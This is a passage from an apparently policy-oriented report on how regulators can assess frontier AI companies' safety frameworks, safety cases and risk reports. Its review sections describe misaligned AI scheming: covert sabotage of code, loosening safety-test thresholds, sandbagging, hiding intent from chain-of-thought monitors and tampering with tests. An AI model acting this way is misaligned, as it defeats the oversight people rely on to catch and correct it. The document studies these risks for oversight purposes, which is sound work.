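xAI also removed specific capability thresholds. Its model Grok 4, released in July 2025, had by then exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. It was only a draft, so xAI could say that it had never adopted those limits. But someone who read only the final version would not know that the company had proposed limits, passed them and then published a framework without them.

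A company that weakens the wording of its framework has not necessarily weakened its practices. It might have simplified its public text while improving its internal process, or corrected a badly set threshold. xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders could not tell whether their practices had weakened. Anthropic did publish its reasons in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. California's requirement that companies justify material changes took effect only after the xAI and Google DeepMind revisions.

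A company may remove a minor commitment from its safety framework before it removes a major one. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that by March 2025 Anthropic had removed a pledge to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. It removed the promise to pause almost a year later. In hindsight, the first deletion was worth asking about, because a company that has not budgeted for a pause will find it harder to carry one out.

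According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause unilaterally.

Officials can detect most of these changes with little effort if they keep every version and compare each one with the one before. Ordinary document-comparison software will show where "will" has become "may" or a number has been removed. A person then has to judge whether the change matters.

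### How the other gradings compare

For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven AI researchers and governance experts to grade nine companies on several aspects of safety, including their frameworks. The panel used SaferAI's list of criteria and some of its evidence, but assigned its own grades and chose how to weigh the criteria. Agreement between the panel and SaferAI is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

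The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so it covers newer texts than SaferAI did. For the five companies that both groups graded, the table also gives the framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

| Company | Version SaferAI scored | Known changes since or by June 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3 in February 2026, with further versions up to July | C+ | B- |
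| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Second framework added in May 2026; rewrite of the first announced in August | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | New version in 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Fuller framework by June 2026 | D+ | C- |
| xAI | August 2025 | Among the companies that had updated by June 2026 | D+ | D |

SaferAI's published scores for the leading developers are largely out of date, but its criteria are still current. Even the newer grades predate the latest changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. An official who cites a grade should state which version of the framework it applies to.

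Anthropic's grade rose in the period when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. One panel member wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but reviewers praised the company's detailed thresholds and its plans for outside review of its risk reports. The grade averages these judgments, and a regulator might care more about the lost promise than the added detail, so the reviewers' written reasons are more useful than the grade.

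Four companies in the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had not published a framework. Mistral, a French company, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the AI Office may hold a framework that the panel never saw.

METR counted what each framework mentions, but a mention is weak evidence of a strong commitment. All twelve frameworks have accountability provisions, yet SaferAI's median score for governance was 20%. Nine address when or how often to test, but SaferAI gave seven companies 10% or less for their testing schedules, so at least four companies must mention the timing of tests without committing to much of a schedule. A checklist is a sensible first step for an official, but a company can satisfy an item on it by writing a single sentence.

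Collman and colleagues applied a much stricter standard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published their critique as the authors' own views. They argue that a company should estimate the total risk left after its safeguards, including risk from dangers nobody has identified, and stop if that risk outweighs the benefits. None of the five frameworks they examined provided for such an estimate. The companies have since revised or replaced all five frameworks, but SaferAI found that later versions also lacked probabilities.

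The value of such estimates depends on whether anyone can put a meaningful number on an unknown danger. Collman and colleagues argue that even a guess gives critics something to test and the company something to update. They are surely right about known dangers, since a company that has studied how its model might help an attacker should be able to give a range. A figure for dangers nobody has thought of would be much weaker evidence, and might make a decision the company had already made look more precise than it was.

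Their method of inserting the qualifications that a company left out is useful even if one rejects that argument. For example, they added "we believe" to Anthropic's statement that its baseline safeguards, called the ASL-2 Standard, were appropriate for all its current models. An official can do the same and then ask for the evidence behind each claim qualified this way.

The gradings disagree most about how the companies rank. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute's panel placed Google DeepMind higher in both editions. Such small differences depend on the criteria, the weights and the version, so a regulator should not use them to decide whom to investigate. The findings that the frameworks lack probabilities and give executives wide discretion are more reliable, because anyone can check them in the text.

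### From wording to conduct

A framework can score well and still be poor. SaferAI, for example, gave credit for defining a capability threshold even if the company had set it too high to identify a dangerous model in time. To judge whether a threshold or safeguard is adequate, reviewers have to examine the reasoning behind it, as outsiders did with a Google DeepMind safety case.

A company may also fail to keep its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card), despite committing to share its evaluation results. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices may score badly because it publishes little. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

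*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 study of earlier pledges, went further by examining what companies said they had done. The researchers sometimes disagreed with a company's claim that its conduct satisfied a commitment. They recommended a standard report that links each commitment to specific actions. A regulator could ask for this as a table, with every promise in one column and dated evidence in the next.

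Graders also have to use judgement. The line between SaferAI's scores of 25% and 50% is not sharp. Its researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so readers cannot tell from the final figures how far apart they began. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential. A regulator that may have to defend its assessment in court should have two people grade separately and record their differences before discussing them.

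### Software as a reader

Language models can read a framework in seconds, and researchers have begun to test how closely the models' judgments match people's. The test most like a regulator's work is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), which used 120 invented extracts from technical documents about AI systems for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Three people with legal training, and then ten language models, rated how likely each extract was to comply with one article of the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5.

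The researchers compared each model's ratings with the median human rating, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.86. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the human median on 113 of the 120 extracts. The human raters agreed only moderately with each other, scoring 0.65 on a different measure, and they rated one extract 1, 5 and 5.

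Some models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated extracts as more compliant than the human median 54% of the time and as less compliant only 2%. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but also its agreement with people. Leniency is a problem for regulators because a lenient model will miss the faults that matter.

These results probably overstate how well the software would do on real frameworks. A language model wrote the extracts and planted many of the faults, whereas company lawyers write real frameworks and have reasons to make a weak commitment sound firm. But the results probably also understate what the software could do now, because the models date from 2025 and current ones are far more capable.

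In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute had five models compare pairs of real AI safety documents, most of them from governments, and rate their similarity on 15 subjects from 0 to 5. On the two pairs that human experts also rated, the models' ratings differed from the experts' by between one and two points on average, which is a lot on that scale. The experts mostly agreed with each other, but they worked from summaries the software had prepared, which may have made their ratings more alike. The models also disagreed among themselves, and the researchers recommend using several rather than one.

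The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a system in which several language models scored the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total, so cost is no obstacle to this kind of scoring. The system rated xAI at about 80% for completeness, while SaferAI gave the company's framework 16%. The two scores cover different documents, but the gap suggests that a complete set of headings does not guarantee a sound plan.

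None of these tests measured whether software can spot a vague promise in a frontier developer's framework. Research on climate reporting comes closer to that task. In *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) adapted the language model ClimateBERT to search 14,584 annual reports from large companies for imprecise climate commitments. Their index is the share of a company's commitments that are not specific, according to a summary published by PRI, a network of responsible investors.

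Much of that method does not carry over to safety frameworks. A specific climate commitment usually contains a number, such as a percentage cut in emissions by 2030, but a safety commitment like "the board must approve every release" can be precise without one. A number can also be useless, as when a company sets a threshold that no model will reach for years. The climate researchers also had thousands of reports, so a few mistakes would matter little, whereas a regulator reads a dozen or so frameworks and may take legal action over a single clause.

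Software therefore seems best suited to finding passages for people to judge. It can list every commitment that lacks a deadline, or compare a framework with the Code of Practice and flag what is missing. Before relying on such software, a regulator could test it on SaferAI's 780 scores, which come with published reasons. The regulator could then test it on newer frameworks that its own staff have graded, in case the software was trained on SaferAI's scores.

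Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their documents to get a favourable assessment from the software. Frontier developers can test drafts on the same models as often as they like, and some of them make those models. A regulator should therefore not rely on a company's own model to grade that company's framework, and should have a person read some of the passages that the software did not flag.

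## An external review of a published safety case

Scoring a framework cannot show whether a particular model is safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the company's evidence and reasoning about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025.

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025 in the paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They considered a model that works inside the company and secretly sabotages its code, research or decisions. The reviewers found that the argument relied on a premise with almost no evidence behind it, and that the test results supported a narrower conclusion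 than the one Google DeepMind drew, though they did not find that the model was dangerous.

### The argument as claims and evidence

Safety engineers often write a safety case as a tree of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model fails these tests", and the evidence for it might be the test scores. In the argument, the author explains why the evidence justifies the claim, or why several smaller claims justify a larger one. Authors can easily leave out the argument in ordinary prose, but its absence is easier to spot in a tree.

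In simplified form, Google DeepMind's tree looks like this:

- Main claim: the model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it was misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend).
  - Claim A: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - Stealth: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the company will oversee the model at least as closely as it oversees people. Evidence: "threat modelling and examples".
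    - Situational awareness: experts agree that the model would need it. Evidence: two papers on how misaligned models might behave.
  - Claim B: the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - Stealth: the model does worse than people on tasks that call for it. Evidence: five tests.
    - Situational awareness: the model fails tasks that call for it. Evidence: eleven tests.

Stealth means acting without overseers noticing, and situational awareness means knowing and using facts about oneself and one's surroundings. The argument is logically valid. If severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, the model cannot cause that harm. A critic therefore has to challenge claim A, claim B or the meaning of the terms.

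The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. Under this method, an argument is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Each such doubt is called a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false, such as a case of severe harm without stealth. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the possibility that the model failed the tests on purpose.

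Some of the faults the reviewers list are departures from the method's own conventions, which discourage "either/or" claims like claim B. They also objected to claim B on practical grounds, because a model with only one of the abilities might still do harm if claim A is wrong. A model with no situational awareness, for instance, might find all the facts it needs in its instructions. They recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities.

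### Scope and purpose

The reviewers could not tell what decision the safety case was meant to support. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests it played some part in the company's assessment. But the model was already available in early April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for it. The paper came out a month later. Google's September 2025 framework describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the approach exploratory.

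The safety case was therefore probably a research paper that the company also cited, rather than the basis for the release. Its main claim refers to "AI model X in deployment Y", as a template would. The reviewers chose to judge it by the standards for a release decision, so some of their findings are less damning, because a research paper doesn't need a hazard log or a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The findings about the stealth premise and the tests still matter, because they concern whether the conclusion follows.

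These tests may matter more in future because Google's current framework, dated 17 April 2026, includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A regulator that receives a similar document could start by asking which decisions it informed, who made them, and when.

The main claim is also broader than the paper's reasoning, since it covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, while the text is about scheming. The abstract says the models are "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, but the diagram says they "could not" cause it. The reviewers were unsure whether the case covered harm from a person misusing a scheming model or from plain mistakes.

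### Defining the harm and the system

Google DeepMind did not define severe harm in the safety case. In another 2025 paper, its researchers described it as harm serious enough to significantly affect humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold they could apply, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

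The reviewers also had to guess where the company would use the model. "Internal deployment" might mean Google DeepMind alone or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The paper did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and monitoring software around it.

The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, which divides it into eleven components. These include the people who assign and approve work, the software that assembles the model's instructions, the model's memory and tools, and the monitors that watch it. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model.

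The safety case also had no clear expiry date. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months, but gave no measurable sign that it no longer held. The company was also trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because those abilities make them more useful. Ordinary product work could therefore invalidate the argument, and the reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to specify which observations would show that it had.

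### Routes to harm and the rigour they call for

Before weighing the evidence, the reviewers worked out for themselves how a model inside Google might cause severe harm. They developed four routes:

- A misaligned model weakens safety software that it helps to write, for example by loosening a threshold in the code that scores safety tests. A more capable successor later exploits the weakness.
- Staff hand over so much work to models that nobody understands the systems well enough to step in when something goes wrong.
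- A misaligned model acts directly, through a chain of steps that each look harmless.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake. A researcher might test it in a supposedly isolated environment but leave it with a privileged account and an open internet connection.

The second and fourth routes require neither stealth nor situational awareness. They count against the main claim as worded, but Google DeepMind could answer them by narrowing the claim to scheming. The other two routes are harder to answer because they involve a misaligned model acting on its own goals. The reviewers argue that such a model's surroundings could make up for some of the abilities it lacks. For example, it could use memory to build up knowledge of the company over many sessions, and busy staff might approve AI-written code with little scrutiny.

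The reviewers then judged how rigorous the safety case needed to be, using three factors from car safety: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and how easily someone could control it. Severity was high by definition, and exposure was substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model. Control was uncertain because scheming is by nature hard to notice. The car and aviation industries would require formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment for such a system.

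Google DeepMind had not published an analysis of this kind. An official can use such an analysis to decide how hard to press the developer, because a doubt that is tolerable for a model that drafts emails may be unacceptable for one that edits monitoring software.

### The premise that severe harm needs exceptional stealth

Two reviewers each took one branch of the tree, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper. The company deserves credit for that, but it did not explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. When a developer lists its own doubts like this, a regulator can question it about each one.

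The most important defeaters concern stealth. Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model watched at least as closely would have to be as good as those employees at hiding its actions to succeed. This assumes that oversight of staff has worked, that oversight of models will be equally strong, and that models resemble people in the ways that matter.

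The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the first assumption, but the reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting the assumption. Google DeepMind itself lists doubts that weaken the other two assumptions. Models work much faster than people and may produce more code than anyone can check, and companies have financial reasons to reduce oversight.

The reviewers also offered two counter-examples, neither of which involved exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

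CrowdStrike refutes the premise that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", if it is taken literally. Knight Capital does not, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But Google DeepMind's argument requires only the narrower premise that people who intend severe harm will fail unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it. Neither incident refutes that premise, because both were accidents. Companies make so many software changes that an occasional disastrous mistake will get through, whereas a saboteur has to get a particular harmful change through without arousing suspicion first.

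The accidents still weaken the narrower premise. If a company's checks missed an honest mistake that could crash millions of computers, they might also miss the same flaw planted on purpose. A saboteur might not need to hide a flaw well if it looked like an ordinary error. Google DeepMind would therefore need evidence that its checks catch deliberate flaws.

A third case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, fits better. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after the trader Jérôme Kerviel hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. He deliberately concealed the bets while subject to the bank's normal controls, and the loss was far above $1 billion, although he was trying to make money rather than cause harm. Google DeepMind might reply that Kerviel was unusually good at concealment, but if a fairly junior trader has "top human-level" stealth, the bar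 is lower than the phrase suggests.

A company could test the premise directly by planting harmful changes in code awaiting review and counting how many its staff and monitors catch. The reviewers similarly recommended evidence of how oversight performs when someone tries to defeat it.

The evidence for the half of claim A about situational awareness was also thin. One of the two cited papers supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but does not establish how much. The other also describes failures that require none, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its developers reward it.

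### What the tests could support

For each test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without real stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a stealthy model only 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely if the model lacks stealth, and it should raise a reader's confidence that the model lacks stealth from 50% to 95%. But a stealthy model might fail half the time, because it underperforms on purpose or because the testers gave it poor tools. A failure is then only 1.9 times as likely if the model lacks stealth, and confidence should rise from 50% to about 66%.

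The reviewers published no figures of this kind, because they considered the probabilities too subjective. They graded the support in words instead:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support to the claim that the models lacked stealth. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and hide the evidence, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past an automated monitor. A third test required long-term planning, so a model could fail it without lacking stealth. The other two were, if anything, slight evidence against the claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

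The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task. A model that understood its situation could still fail because it gave up too early or used its tools badly.

Even perfect tests of the language model would not fully support the main claim, which is about a deployed system. Most of the tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn about its surroundings if it worked for weeks with a memory. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that the model might have been sandbagging, but took no measures to rule it out.

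### Three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will occur. The reviewers wrote three, partly to turn scattered doubts into arguments that a developer would have to answer.

In the first counter-case, the reviewers criticise the reliance on test scores. Besides problems with individual tests, they note that engineers of the most dangerous systems typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. No AI developer could meet that standard, so it is of little use as a pass mark, but it gives regulators good reason to ask for other kinds of evidence alongside the scores.

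In the second, the reviewers argue the company has not shown that human oversight works. The paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. People also tend to trust automated systems too much and to ignore frequent alerts.

The third concerns the processes and decisions around the product. A test result for one version may not apply after an update, and a model that helps write the testing software could tamper with it. A company might also override its safety staff under commercial pressure. To answer these points, a developer would need records of how it controls changes, protects its tests and makes decisions. A study of a model's abilities would not normally contain these records.

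### What the review cost and which steps helped

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months for a single round of comments. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before the work began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had far less contact with the developer than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

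The team collectively knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing. Some members had never worked on a safety case. The reviewers suggest that new teams hold a workshop with an expert and practise on a small safety case that another team has already reviewed.

Each member began by reading the paper alone and writing down their doubts. This step took the least effort and was among the most productive. The combined notes already contained many of the later findings, and the more experienced members spotted more. The structured work that followed left some good early points undeveloped, such as that the paper examines whether the model can scheme but not whether it is inclined to. A regulator with few staff could probably get much of the benefit by having several experienced people read a document separately and compare notes.

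Formally weighing the evidence was less useful. The two people who did it found that it made them examine the tests carefully, but that the output was "not directly useful". They recommend it only if there is time. The team did not assess overall confidence in the main claim because the argument had too many unanswered defeaters for that to be worthwhile.

The reviewers also spent much of their time reconstructing information Google DeepMind had not provided, such as the description of the system. They write that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, so it could reject incomplete safety cases early, request what is missing, and save its reviewers weeks of guesswork.

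### Safety cases or risk reports

Google DeepMind had set out its argument explicitly, so the reviewers could find the weak premise. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that governments should encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to check compliance with future rules. A safety case lets a company choose its methods but makes it responsible for showing that they work. This suits a field in which detailed rules soon go out of date. Buhl and colleagues also warn that regulators will need enough capacity to review the documents.

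Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would prioritise risk reports over safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish the important evidence for and against a model's safety, including incidents, broken commitments, staff views and risks they cannot rule out. They would not have to estimate the level of risk. Outside experts without conflicts of interest would check the report and comment on any redactions. Greenblatt worries that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their thinking, especially if the company would carry on even if the argument failed.

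Greenblatt himself raises an obvious objection about the burden of proof. Evidence about new models is sparse, and companies can avoid looking for bad news. Missing evidence counts against the company in a safety case, because the company has not shown that the model is safe, but in a risk report the same gap can look like a lack of evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he doubts that a poor safety case would lead anyone to take strong action. He suggests that a company could include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticise it.

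In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) blame the way AI researchers have adapted the method. In industries such as aerospace, engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system is retired, recording each hazard and what they did about it. AI safety cases tend to focus on the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can lead to "paper safety", documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and they see Greenblatt's criticism as a version of this complaint.

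That is a fair defence of safety cases done well, but a company under commercial pressure could still produce a safety case that makes its system safe only on paper. Risk reports have the same weakness. One reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that a new name would make staff franker about extreme dangers.

Anthropic's recent policies combine the two approaches. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said its policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it adopted a new policy that introduced risk reports and, as GovAI points out, no longer committed it to producing such a case. But Anthropic still recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, and that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

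The choice between safety cases and risk reports depends largely on what happens when an argument fails. A commenter on *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* observed that safety cases look quite different if someone evaluates them and can restrict a company's work when safety is in doubt. None of the laws in the EU, California or New York requires a regulator's approval before release, so a failed safety case would not by itself block a model. Under these laws, risk reports probably give officials more to act on, because a specific incident or broken commitment can justify further questions.

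But a report that only collects facts lets a company avoid explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. So regulators should probably ask for regular risk reports, along with a short argument for each major release that lists the assumptions it depends on. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, that list would have included the assumption that Google's staff and monitors can catch deliberate sabotage, and an official could have asked how often they catch it.

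## Reviews with access to confidential evidence

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to guess at facts that the company could have supplied. By contrast, when METR reviewed three of Anthropic's risk documents between October 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic showed it unpublished text and internal evidence and answered its questions. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but in the third review it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Several of the faults METR found in that review could not be seen in the published documents.

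### What Anthropic shared and how METR graded it

The first two documents are about sabotage, in which a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic called its report a pilot partly because it wanted to practise internal and external review before its policy required a full argument of this kind. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers the same danger in Claude Opus 4.6.

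The third document is a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In it, Anthropic argues that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model is at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR assessed this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

In each review, METR picked out the main claims and gave them up to three grades. The grade for information depended on whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and whether it left out anything it could easily have added. The grade for reasoning depended on whether the evidence supported the claim. The third grade recorded whether METR agreed with the claim, considering evidence from any source.

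METR also sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the document's main conclusion, a significant issue adds real uncertainty without overturning it, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR recorded no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
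| Confidential evidence | Full text, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one staff interview | Five redacted passages, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of monitoring for faster AI research |
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 | 5 |
| Claims with significant faults in reasoning | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Claims METR fully agreed with | 14 | 9 | 4 |
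| METR's view of the main conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

The March figures are for the draft that METR first received, and the May figures are from its updated review.

In 2025, METR worried that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning, but was reassured by the model's limited abilities. By March 2026 Anthropic had a more capable model, Opus 4.6, and METR had two main objections. Anthropic had tested the model's goals largely in artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests. Anthropic also had little evidence to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

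In private correspondence, Anthropic persuaded METR to drop three of its concerns in March. Anthropic also disclosed that its experiment on how well the model could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors.

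### The assurance checklist

An outside reviewer can follow an argument without being able to see the facts it depends on. In 2025 METR therefore listed ten assumptions and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR calls this an assurance checklist, and had used a similar one with OpenAI for GPT-5. The assumptions included these:

- Anthropic did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
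- Nobody has seen the model sandbag at any point in training, and the company ran monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR's access is good enough for it to get performance comparable to the best seen inside the company.
- There is no known reason to think that the model's written reasoning is misleading.
- The company has not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential for setting an upper limit on the model's dangerous abilities.

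The last item, the company's confirmation that it withheld nothing essential, is especially useful because it turns an omission into a false statement. Without that confirmation, a company could leave out a worrying test result without lying.

METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic's employees read the answers. To check for misrepresentation, it also got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check on a whole company.

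The checklist exposed an error about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. Such pressure can make the chain of thought less useful to monitors that may read it for signs of bad intent. For example, a model penalised in training for writing "I will cheat on this test" may learn to cheat without writing it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

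Anthropic's first answer was probably an honest mistake, which came to light only after a follow-up question. METR could not publish the completed checklist, so outsiders cannot tell which of the other assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

Officials could adapt the checklist for any developer. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that others can cleanly verify. A checklist helps because the reviewer writes the claims. Cotra also points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a checklist cannot fix that. A company whose monitoring cannot detect sandbagging might truthfully confirm that it has seen none.

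### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed from the 2025 document. METR used four tests, and applied them again in March 2026:

- **Scope:** how much did the company remove, and on what subjects?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
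- **Materiality:** does the missing text bear on any of the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the company?

The 2025 redactions were small and covered technical subjects such as how Anthropic trains its models and filters their data. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR accepted its reasons, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.

In March, METR thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five redacted passages with little downside. It also suggested a more accurate label for another passage. Anthropic had redacted that passage for "public safety reasons", but it also concerned operational security. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

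For readers who cannot see the redacted text, the most useful test is probably whether it is material to the reviewer's assessment. In 2025, for example, Anthropic withheld its estimate of the increase in effective computing power behind Opus 4, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed. METR agreed with these redactions and told readers that no others were material to its assessment. Readers also knew that an important part of the argument depended on Anthropic's word, because METR could not directly verify the estimate.

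These tests apply only to text that a company wrote and then removed. In May, METR had no specific redactions to judge, although Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included that evidence. A company could therefore do well on all four tests by keeping sensitive facts out of its document from the start. California's rule that companies must describe their redactions has the same gap.

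Redactions mattered much more in METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

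The evidence that AI is speeding up a company's research is often a trade secret. If the risk from AI speeding up research grows, the public will probably be able to check less of the evidence and will depend more on reviewers who can see it in confidence.

### The survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and so could not fully automate AI research. Models had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

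The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would have given the same answer as if they had all thought it was 1%. Anthropic was trying to show that the risk was very low, but its survey could not distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one.

Eleven people chose the lowest answer. Of the other five, three thought that such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five again and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

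One of the five did not directly answer the question even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but wrote in its report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The first answers had split 11 to 5. After the follow-up, the accurate count was 15 to 0 with one answer missing, but Anthropic presented it as 16 to 0.

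Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in a way that made their answer imply less risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

| Fault | Where METR could find it |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people answered | Published documents |
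| Five people changed or withdrew higher answers after Anthropic contacted them | Published system card |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research | Published risk report |
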